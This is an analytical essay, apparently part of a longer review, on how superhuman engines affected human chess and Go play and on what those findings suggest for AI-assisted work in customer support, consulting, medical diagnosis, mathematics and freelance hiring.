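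Other answers in the survey suggest that style has survived to some extent. Eighty per cent of respondents thought professionals were recognisable from their moves, and 61 per cent said even modern elite grandmasters had a dominant style. But when asked to label the styles of ten leading grandmasters, respondents largely agreed on only four. Opinions cannot establish whether play has become more uniform, and the evidence from openings on Lichess was also weak.

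### Chess960 as a response

Chess960 has 960 possible starting positions, so nobody can memorise much analysis of the one that comes up. Carlsen has long promoted it for this reason, and in 2025 he and the investor Jan Henric Buettner launched a tour under the name Freestyle Chess. FIDE had fought with the organisers over the right to award a world title, but joined them in holding a championship in Germany in February 2026, where Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana 2½–1½ in the final.

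If memorised openings had been inflating some players' results, players should finish in a different order in Chess960. The table compares their final places with their ratings in ordinary chess that month.

| Player | Slow-game rating | Rapid rating | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 2,840 | 2,832 | 1 |
| Fabiano Caruana | 2,795 | 2,727 | 2 |
| Nodirbek Abdusattorov | 2,751 | 2,703 | 3 |
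| Vincent Keymer | 2,776 | 2,627 | 4 |
| Hans Niemann | 2,725 | 2,646 | 5 |
| Arjun Erigaisi | 2,775 | 2,741 | 6 |
| Levon Aronian | 2,729 | 2,731 | 7 |
| Javokhir Sindarov | 2,726 | 2,727 | 8 |

The order was close to that of the slow-game ratings (a rank correlation of 0.76). It was almost uncorrelated with the rapid ratings (0.05), even though the event used rapid time limits. Eight players are too few to draw firm conclusions from either number.

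The 2025 tour results hint at a difference. Aronian won two of the five events and finished second overall, although he ranked only 18th in the world the following February. Gukesh, the reigning world champion, finished eighth in one event and joint eleventh in another. Sindarov came last in the 2026 championship and then won the tournament that decided who would challenge Gukesh. Perhaps Gukesh and Sindarov depend more on preparation than their rivals do, but a handful of short events could easily produce such results by chance.

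The starting positions add to the luck. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that some positions are more complex than others. Each game of the 2026 final began from a different position, so a player who had White in an especially favourable one did not have to defend it with Black in the next game. Playing every position twice, with colours reversed, would make the comparison fairer.

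### Who decides what counts as a good move

In 1997, Kasparov suspected that a human had secretly helped Deep Blue. Today, a player who finds an astonishing move is more likely to be suspected of secretly using a computer. Anicker traces this reversal of authority through 271 hours of broadcast commentary from 2013 to 2024, with transcripts totaling 2.2 million words. The broadcasts cover five world championships and six Candidates tournaments, which select the challenger for the title.

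In 2013, the commentators worked without engines to offer a human view. This was awkward because viewers with an engine at home knew more about the position than the grandmasters on screen. From 2014, broadcasts included a bar showing which side the engine rated as better, but not the move it recommended. Commentators now check the bar before they judge a position, and they back down when their view conflicts with it. If they want to praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they may call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that occurs 24 times in the transcripts.

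Anicker describes this as a change in the kind of agency that engines have. Commentators have always talked about engines as if they had opinions, which he calls weak agency, and the transcripts contain 158 instances of phrases such as "the engine says". An engine gains strong agency when people also let it decide whose moves are good. He argues that experts and engines shared this authority until neural networks arrived, and that only engines have it now.

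The word counts are weak evidence for this history. The 158 instances average one every hour and three-quarters, and Anicker reports totals for the whole period, not yearly figures, so the counts cannot show a change over time. His argument about timing depends on his own reading of selected passages and interviews. The changes in the broadcasts are better evidence, as is the growing use of accuracy scores, which define good play as agreement with an engine.

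Anbarci and Ismail would go further and use engines to settle tied matches, awarding victory to the player with the lower error total. Under their rule, Irina Krush would have won the 2022 US women's championship, which she lost to Jennifer Yu in a hectic tie-break game. But the rule can penalise a sensible decision. In the last slow game of the 2018 world championship, Carlsen was about a pawn ahead but offered a draw because he expected to win the rapid tie-break, which he did, 3–0. The rule would have counted the offer as a one-pawn error, raising his total for the game to 6.2, against 5.9 for Caruana.

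### Why people still pay for human chess

Chess skill has kept its value mainly because the rules ban engine help during games. In centaur tournaments, where players can use engines, conventional ratings hardly predicted who would win. The same would probably happen in ordinary tournaments if organisers could not enforce the ban.

Statistics alone cannot enforce the ban on engine help. Suppose an honest player matches the engine on 55 per cent of 30 graded moves, and a cheat of the same strength gets help with three moves per game. The cheat's match rate rises only to 59.5 per cent, but chance alone typically shifts the rate in a single game by about nine percentage points. To avoid accusing innocent people, an investigator might wait until the average was four standard errors above normal, which would take about 65 games. Organisers therefore also have to keep phones and other devices away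 from the board.

Spectators could watch far better chess for free by running two engines against each other. Anicker argues that they prefer human games because people care about winning and can lose a brilliant game with one mistake. Engines add to the drama of these games, since the evaluation bar immediately shows a beginner that a grandmaster has blundered. The 2026 world championship broadcast combined commentary from three grandmasters with a move predictor and estimates of each player's winning chances (ChessBase, *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match*, 2026). Chess websites have also tried faster games, heart-rate monitors and a booth where players can talk to the audience during a game.

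These changes have altered which skills earn money. A presenter no longer needs to be a strong player, because an engine supplies the analysis and the presenter can concentrate on telling the story. Engines substitute for a presenter's chess knowledge and complement a talent for entertainment. Anicker believes that some elite players now earn more from streaming than from prizes. One competitor in the 2024 Candidates tournament said he would not have played if he had not been able to make videos about his games.

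Prize money suggests that sponsors value contests between unaided players much more than those in which players use engines. The eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments awarded a total of about €132,000 between 2005 and 2008. The three-day Chess960 championship in 2026 had a prize fund of $300,000 for eight players, and first prize at each main event of the 2025 tour was $200,000. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

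The money is not secure, however. An investment firm put $12 million into Freestyle Chess in 2024, but the organisers cancelled an event in Delhi after struggling to interest investors, and the full tour did not return in 2026. Hikaru Nakamura refused to defend his Chess960 title that year, partly because the prize fund was less than a third of what he had expected.

The evidence on participation is also mixed. Lichess alone hosts more than 90 million games a month, but Ben-Moshe and Genesove's records of slow individual tournaments contain about 48,000 games a month before the pandemic and 30,000 a month from September 2021 to November 2023. Their sample leaves out team events and players rated below 1,500, so it would miss many newcomers, but there is no sign in it that the online boom had spread to serious tournament play. Anicker writes that chess is attracting larger audiences and supporting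 more careers, but he gives no figures for viewers, incomes or coaching fees.

Sceptics can reasonably call human chess a protected niche. Its customers pay to watch people compete, and its rules exclude engines even though they play better, so its survival is weak evidence about markets where customers want the best result. Anicker largely agrees, and contrasts chess with radiology, where an accurate diagnosis matters more than who makes it.

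Within chess, too, people have lost most of the work in which only the result matters. Grandmasters once had special authority on whether an opening was sound or a sacrifice correct, but anyone with a phone can now get a better answer for free.

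## Go as a second test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Programs overtook people much faster in Go than in chess. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. DeepMind's head, Hassabis, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that many experts had thought such a win was still a decade away. Players could not use AlphaGo, but in February 2017 they got Leela, a free program that was also stronger than any human. Professionals soon chose much better opening moves in their own games, where the rules ban programs. But the improvement was probably worth only about two extra wins per 100 games, and memorised sequences may account for some of it.

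### How much opening moves improved

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves, the first thirty from each of 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019. They used a later program, Leela Zero, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move. A player's move quality in a game is

quality = (1/15) × Σ (pₙ − p*ₙ)

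where pₙ is the chance of winning after the player's nth move, p*ₙ is the chance after the program's preferred move, and the sum covers the player's fifteen moves. If the program's move would give a 52 per cent chance and the player's move gives 49 per cent, the move scores −3. A player who always agreed with the program would score zero.

The average was −2.47 before Leela's release and rose by 0.756 points afterwards, closing about 30 per cent of the shortfall. This estimate comes from a regression that followed the same players over time and controlled for the opponent. A second version lets the gain grow over time, and its coefficients imply an improvement of about 0.15 points in spring 2017 and 1.3 points by the end of 2019.

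Everyone could download Leela at the same time, so this design has no control group comparable to the Soviet players in the study of chess computers. Other comparisons still suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Move quality had barely changed in the two years before Leela. It improved more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where players had less exposure to AI. Move quality did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program so much weaker than the best professionals that its expected win rate against them was about one game in 30,000. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. Soldiers may have had less time for Go, but that would not explain the other comparisons.

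The size of the gain is harder to judge. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The post criticises a different study, but a finding by Choi and colleagues gives its argument some support: one more point of average move quality was associated with 2.6 more wins per 100 games. The gain of 0.756 points would therefore mean about two more wins per 100 games against an opponent who had not improved. For evenly matched players, that is worth roughly 14 Elo points, close to the 11 points that Gaessler and Piezunka estimated for access to chess computers.

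By the program's estimates, fifteen moves that are each 0.756 percentage points better raise the chance of winning by about 11 percentage points. Those estimates assume that both sides will play the rest of the game as well as the program would. People make larger mistakes later in the game, so a small lead from the opening has less effect on who wins.

### Who improved, and at what stage

Players under 27 improved by about 0.2 points more than older ones. Relative to older players, they also won 2.4 more games per 100 than before, but better opening moves explain only about a fifth of that increase. Some of the rest may have come from the normal progress of young professionals, which is hard to measure because the data include only two years before Leela.

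The younger players' additional gain came mostly in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies roughly 0.02 points per move after the thirtieth. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when the board is nearly empty and uncertainty is greatest. A simpler explanation is that openings recur, so players can prepare them at home. The measure also becomes less sensitive once one side is almost certain to win, because few moves then change the odds.

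According to the study's abstract, less skilled players gained the most, but the difference was modest. The top tenth of players reduced their shortfall by up to 44.8 per cent, compared with up to 49.3 per cent for the bottom two tenths. Another analysis found larger gains at the lower end of the scale, but it sorted individual performances instead of players, so a strong player's bad game counted as a low-skill result. All the players were professionals, so the finding does not show how amateurs fared. It agrees with the evidence from chess computers, but not with the online study in which stronger chess players improved more per review.

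### Learning or memorising

Since professionals cannot consult a program during a game, Choi and colleagues attribute the better moves to learning. They found that players increasingly chose the move the program rated best, and that the result held whether they examined only the first 15 moves or as many as the first 60. Neither finding shows whether players understood the moves or remembered them, because a player who had memorised the program's openings would also match it more often. The improvement was greatest in games between two young players, which could mean that both had learned more, or that both stayed longer in sequences they had studied.

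Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested memorisation more directly in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used the program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of each professional game between 1950 and 2021. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

The researchers reasoned that if players were only copying a program, the moves that differed from its first choice should not have improved. About 60 per cent of moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved as well. But a program typically shows several good moves, and different programs may rank different moves first. A player could have memorised Leela Zero's first choice, or KataGo's second, and still been counted as not copying.

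Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the database. This is better evidence of understanding, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Much of Go's opening theory consists of standard sequences played in one corner, so a player can use a memorised sequence at move 30 even if the position on the whole board is new.

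In another test, players responded better than before when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Players could have studied the most likely departures in advance, but not all of them. Together, the tests make it unlikely that memory explains the whole improvement, though they do not show how much of it came from memory.

### Whether players became more inventive

Shin and colleagues define a game's novel move as the first one that makes its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. If the first nine moves have been played before in that order but the tenth has never followed them, the tenth is the novel move. Their novelty index is 60 minus the novel move's number, so this game scores 50, and a game whose novel move is the sixth scores 54. The index had been falling for decades because each new game adds to the stock of known sequences, but it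 jumped after 2016.

Novelty may matter because good moves can go unnoticed for generations if everyone learns from the same masters. A program that trains by playing against itself does not learn the masters' habits. The table shows how the quality of novel moves changed, with the quality of other moves before AI set to zero.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
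| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as others, nearly closing the gap in quality, but they remained slightly worse on average. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, so novel moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the improvement over 60 moves. They could have had a larger indirect effect, because every position that follows is new too. The study cannot establish this, and the researchers leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play.

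The increase in novelty does not seem to come entirely from players copying AI. It remained when the researchers looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also remained when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the pre-AlphaGo record, so that humans who repeated those sequences no longer counted as original. However, those moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what professionals may have seen in private study.

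Other research on the same period found that play became more uniform. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, recorded the first eight alternating moves in a corner in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 per cent of play before Leela, and their share reached 37 per cent afterwards. The sum of the squared shares of all sequences, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

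Both findings can be true because a new game can consist of familiar parts. If each of the four corners has 20 common sequences, players could produce 160,000 combinations without inventing anything in any corner. The novelty index would count many of the resulting games as early departures from past play.

Top players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think strong players are better able to work out why a program's suggestion is good. This is compatible with weaker players having improved slightly more overall, since they had larger mistakes to remove.

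The broad plan of the opening changed much less than the details of corner play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first move by each side in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and then increased moderately. Players' choices shifted unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change had returned to its earlier level by the most recent years. No new families of openings appeared on the scale of the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals overturned centuries of theory. Beheim notes that programs trained without human games also arrived at openings much like modern human ones.

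Agreement with a program is not always a sign of imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves had been growing more like those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero over 300 years, although the increase became much steeper in 2017. According to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, makes the same choice as AI more than 37 per cent of the time. That is close to the average of about 40 per cent over the first 60 moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which include games going back to 1950.

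Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied play beyond the opening. They represented each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. Two of these are strongly linked if adding stones to the board tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will control both. They called the network's largest eigenvalue strategic tension. It is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once. Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high.

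The study's title is stronger than its evidence. The rise in tension began about eight years before AlphaGo, so superhuman programs cannot be the whole cause. High tension is also not in itself a sign of skill, because beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce more than either group of professionals. The rise does suggest that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, which they could hardly do by memorising openings alone.

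### The top of the profession

Free programs have not made the best players equal. Lantz judges in *go lives* that Shin Jin-seo dominates Go more than Carlsen dominates chess. Shin also won a series against KataGo in July 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. However, he had a head start of two stones (Jung 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*), so the result does not mean that people have caught up with AI.

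Lee Sedol retired in 2019. *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* (Yeon, 2026) reports that a major reason was AI's effect on the meaning of his profession. In a magazine interview quoted in the forum thread *Article* (Blass, 2026), Lee said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". One champion's retirement does not show that others are leaving. At least the very best players could still earn a lot by winning. Shin earned about $920,000 in prize money in 2020, three years after Leela's release.

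Programs may also have changed who can reach the top. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, notes that Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament in 2022. One player's run cannot establish that free training made the top ranks easier to reach. Choi and colleagues had no records of how much individual professionals used the programs, so they could not test whether those with more computing power gained an advantage. The studies of moves also contain no data on teaching income, which free programs could plausibly have reduced.

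### What Go adds to the evidence from chess

Chess players had almost thirty years to adjust, from 1977 to 2005, and books, databases and the internet also changed in that time. Within about two years, Go professionals went from having only programs too weak to learn from to having one that could beat them all. Go is therefore better evidence that training with a superhuman program can improve experts' unaided play.

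The programs also gave learners more information than early chess computers, which only played a move in reply. A modern Go program shows three to five candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the next five to ten moves it expects. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares the period when Korean professionals could learn only from AlphaGo with the period when they could test their own positions on a later program. According to a comment on Karlsson's website, the researchers think the later program helped because it showed its reasoning. That overstates what the program shows, since players see numbers and continuations and have to work out the explanation themselves.

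Elite Go players appear to have improved far more than elite chess players, but the studies measured different parts of the game. The main study of chess masters left out the first ten moves, where memory matters most. The main Go results cover the first thirty moves of games that average more than 200, and the improvement shrinks when later moves are included. If chess researchers had graded only openings, they might have found a larger improvement too.

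This evidence covers only people who train with a program and then play alone. It cannot test the finding that Elo ratings hardly predicted results in centaur chess, or show whether some professionals would be unusually good at working with KataGo during a game. Organisers could investigate both by having the same professionals play one series without help and another in which both sides consult the same program on identical computers. If Shin Jin-seo's usual lead over his rivals disappeared in the second series, the program would have replaced the skill that now sets him apart. Games between KataGo alone and the assisted professionals would show whether the professionals contributed anything to the program's moves.

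## What carries over to paid work and business

Human skill still decided who won in some kinds of chess but not in others, and jobs differ from one another at least as much. A medical student who sits an exam without a computer is like a grandmaster at an ordinary tournament. A translator whose rivals all use the same language model is closer to a centaur player. Studies of customer support and consulting suggest that AI helps weaker workers most. Across many tasks, a person working with AI does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Far fewer studies cover rivals who all have AI, as centaur players did.

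### The case for generalising from chess

Krakowski and colleagues argue that their findings extend to business, where machines can now also make predictions that experts used to make. They expect substitution to go even further there, because a firm that ignores a cheaper way of working may lose its customers, while a chess player can stay in conventional chess, which they call a "legacy niche".

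This contrast is not absolute. Conventional chess survives because the ban on engines binds every competitor, and some markets have similar rules. Examiners ban phones, and a law that only doctors may prescribe a drug binds every clinic. A single firm that gives up AI has no such protection, because its rivals can keep using it.

Other differences limit how far AI can replace people in business. Chess has one goal and fixed rules, whereas a company's departments may want different things, and people negotiate over the goals or break the rules. Krakowski and colleagues add that machines do poorly when data are scarce or when the future is unlike the past. Language models have become much better at loosely defined tasks since they published this in early 2022. The point about conflicting goals has held up better, because a company with an accurate sales forecast still has to decide whether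 it prefers growth or profit.

AI may also replace only part of an expert's skill. Krakowski and colleagues give the example of perfumers, some of whom kept working alongside data scientists after AI entered the fragrance industry. Machines took over part of the problem-solving, but they could not smell a fragrance or predict the emotions it would trigger as well as the perfumers could. An expert in such a job keeps some of the old advantage, whereas a lead in chess rating helped at most a tenth as much in centaur games as it had before.

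Firms can also train their staff, so Krakowski and colleagues think experts in business have a better chance of learning to work with AI than grandmasters had. They advise companies to team people who are skilled at working with AI with experts in the field. They cannot test this advice with their data because chess players compete mostly as individuals.

### Six questions about a job

Which chess result applies to a job depends on the answers to six questions.

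| Question | Example from chess | What to expect at work |
|---|---|---|
| May people use AI while they compete? | Conventional chess bans it | Under a ban, unaided skill decides, and AI matters only through training |
| Does AI alone do at least as well as a person with AI? | Engines reached about this point in the 2010s | If so, buyers who want only the result have little reason to pay for the person |
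| Do all rivals have equally good AI? | Strong engines are free | If so, the AI itself gives nobody a lead |
| Can better work still change the result? | Nearly all top correspondence games end in draws | If not, extra skill stops paying |
| Does pay depend on rank or output? | Two players share one point | With rank, one person's gain is another's loss; with output, everyone can gain |
| Do buyers want a person to do the work? | Spectators prefer human games | If so, a better machine is only a partial substitute |

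The answers can differ within one career. A programmer may have to pass an interview without AI and then use it all day at work, so the interview would select for a skill that matters less in the job.

### Customer support and consulting

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to support agents during customer chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. An earlier version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

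With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The earlier version of the paper put the gain at 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled agents. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it could pass on what the best agents knew. The experts lost part of their lead as their colleagues began using the same methods.

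Agents who had used the assistant kept some of this gain during software outages, when they still worked faster than before they had it. This resembles the gain from chess computers more than the loss from the button that revealed the best move, perhaps because agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster. Customer ratings rose most for agents who had been in the lowest fifth before the experiment and fell for those in the highest fifth. Very low or very high ratings tend to move towards the average anyway, but this would also happen in the control group, so it should not explain the difference. The agents chose when to use the assistant, and the best ones may have accepted replies that were worse than their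 own.

*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes from the first of these studies that AI in customer service "complements rather than replaces human judgement". The study cannot support the claim that AI doesn't replace human judgement, because it did not test the assistant answering customers by itself. It shows that the assistant helped the agents, but leaves open whether the agents added anything to what the AI could have done alone.

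For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On a set of 18 tasks suited to the model, those with access completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Consultants who had scored below average on a preliminary task improved by 43 per cent and the others by 17 per cent. These two figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they exaggerate how much the weaker half caught up, because someone who had a bad day on the first task would probably have improved without AI.

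The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. Newer models are far better, so this problem is weak evidence of where AI fails today. But the consultants with access accepted bad advice on a problem that most of their unaided colleagues solved, which is the opposite mistake to a centaur player overruling a good engine move.

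### Whether the pair beats the AI

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

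People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 65 per cent of the time. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so on the same assumption they would win only about 40 per cent of the time.

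The same researchers had found a similar result in 2024, when most of the experiments involved older kinds of AI. The combination then fell short of the better partner by 0.23. The new figure's 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the old one, so there is no clear sign that the shortfall has grown. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights a split in the 2024 results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Chess belongs in the second group because engines are so much stronger than people, and more jobs will join it as AI improves.

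The average loss is probably somewhat exaggerated. Suppose a person and an AI would both score 70 in the long run, but an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average 71.7, so a combination whose true score is also 70 will appear to lose 1.7 points on average. The exaggeration is greatest when the person and the AI are evenly matched, and it cannot explain large losses relative to a far stronger AI.

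Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (9 per cent) included the AI working alone. Chess research has the same gap. The experiments that did include it may also be unusual. Because the meta-analysis requires peer review, many of the AI systems in it will be out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their software may have missed studies or misread statistics, and that they checked only small samples by hand.

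The results suggest ways to make a person more useful. Human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, also found better results in experiments where participants learned how their decisions had turned out and saw explanations of the AI's advice. Both findings come from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways. Feedback has limits too. Correspondence chess players have had years of results to learn from, but they no longer visibly improve on their engines.

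### Diagnosis

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft built on language models and promoted in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the doctor or the system had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis.

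MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reported that physicians in the first version of the test were 20 per cent accurate, despite a median of 12 years' experience. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that all 21 were generalists and could not consult books, search engines or colleagues. The new results partly answer this objection, since access to references closed only about a quarter of the gap. Teams of specialists, who would see many such patients in practice, still did not take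 part.

The study also leaves the question about pairs open. EconoTimes reports no score for physicians working with MAI-DxO, and Microsoft's planned hospital study will compare the system with physicians' independent assessments. A rough calculation suggests that pairing might add little to the AI's accuracy. If physicians are right in 36 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI is right, they would know the answer in about 6 of the 17 cases per 100 that the AI gets wrong. Someone who always knew whom to believe would then be right in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for the AI alone. The physicians would cancel that gain if they also replaced one in 14 of the AI's correct diagnoses with a wrong one. The possible gain is probably smaller in practice, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder for doctors too.

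A smaller study shows that doctors can still improve on a program that outperforms them when they work with it. *LungDiag* describes a program for diagnosing respiratory diseases, which researchers tested against nine specialists on 110 patient records. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false diagnoses. The program scored 0.745 for its first choice, the best physician scored 0.541, and physicians who used the program scored 0.834.

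The program's three leading suggestions together scored 0.927, so the right answer was often on its list but not at the top. A specialist who can choose among three plausible diseases can therefore improve on the program's first suggestion, even if the specialist would have done worse alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess teams benefited similarly from a manager who chose between two moves. However, the reported significance test compares assisted physicians with unassisted ones, and with 110 records, the assisted physicians' lead over the program alone is only suggestive.

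Real patients also provide information that written cases leave out. In another 2026 study, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked from text alone, while doctors also have to consider images, sounds and a patient's manner, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes. If a doctor examines the patient and passes the findings to an AI, the two do different parts of the job, and that arrangement did better in the meta-analysis.

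Patients may also prefer a human doctor. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when they expected a doctor to make the diagnosis, compared with 26 per cent when they expected a computer to make it. That preference may have weakened, as many people now ask chatbots about their health. It is also weaker than spectators' preference for chess between humans, because patients mostly want to get well.

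### How long human guidance lasts in mathematics

In chess, people visibly improved on engines' play for perhaps ten years after engines caught up with the best players. Mathematics may be at an earlier point in the same process, or may go through it much faster.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers. An internal version of its Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided that work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026).

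The first result shows that AI can now make a major discovery unaided. Nobody reported what the agents in the second would have done without Pagano, so that result doesn't show that AI still needs guidance in number theory. A fair test would give one model many open problems and randomly assign a mathematician to half of them, with the same computing budget for each problem. If the model solved 20 per cent alone and 30 per cent with help, researchers would need about 290 problems in each half to detect the difference reliably.

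Human help may do less harm in mathematics than in chess. A centaur player who overrules a good engine move can't undo the decision. A mathematician who suggests a bad approach wastes time, but a proof checker will reject a faulty proof, and the AI can try something else. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

Access is also less equal than in chess. Both discoveries came from models that the companies had not released. A mathematician who can use such a model has an advantage over rivals who can't, at least until the company releases it.

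### When every rival has AI

Most of these studies compare people with AI to people without it, so they say little about competition once everybody has adopted it.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for applicants who had tailored their letter to the job, because a good letter took effort and better workers were more likely to make that effort. Once language models let anyone produce a tailored letter in seconds, employers stopped paying extra.

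The researchers then simulated hiring when letters no longer reveal anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Real employers could use other evidence, such as reviews or a short paid trial. Still, the best freelancers can lose work even if AI has not changed how well they do the job, because clients find it harder to tell how good they are. Chess players avoid this problem because their ratings are public.

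Some evidence also suggests that stronger competitors keep or extend their lead. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, but those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

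This is the reverse of the result in customer support, perhaps because the AI gives a different kind of advice. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a common question and can usually send it as it stands. A shop owner who asks how to raise profits gets a list of ideas and has to work out which suit the shop, and knowing the business helps with that. Similarly, Riedl and Weidmann's participants tended to do better with AI if they did well alone.

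Krakowski and colleagues expect different people to gain the advantage. They think managers with deep knowledge of one field often lack the technical and social skills needed to work well with AI. Similarly, most of the tournament winners they could trace came from computing. Since then, language models have made technical skill less necessary, because anyone can give them instructions in ordinary words. That should help experts who could not have configured a chess engine. It also makes the skill of using AI easier to learn, so having it gives less of an advantage.

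The Kenyan experiment cannot show whether expertise would still be an advantage if every business had AI, because many of the owners' rivals had no AI adviser. Researchers could test this by giving the adviser to every shop in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others. If the strongest shops pulled further ahead in the towns with AI, expertise would still be an advantage. If profits became more equal, or different shops took the lead, the outcome would resemble the centaur result.

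### A support centre and two rival consultancies

Suppose a support centre pays agents $5 for each issue they resolve. An experienced agent resolves three an hour and a novice two. An AI assistant raises the novice's output by 34 per cent, to 2.68, and leaves the experienced agent's unchanged. The novice's pay rises from $10 to $13.40 an hour, while the experienced agent still earns $15. The experienced agent's lead shrinks from 50 to 12 per cent with no loss of pay, whereas in a chess game between the two, a better result for the novice would mean a worse one for the experienced player.

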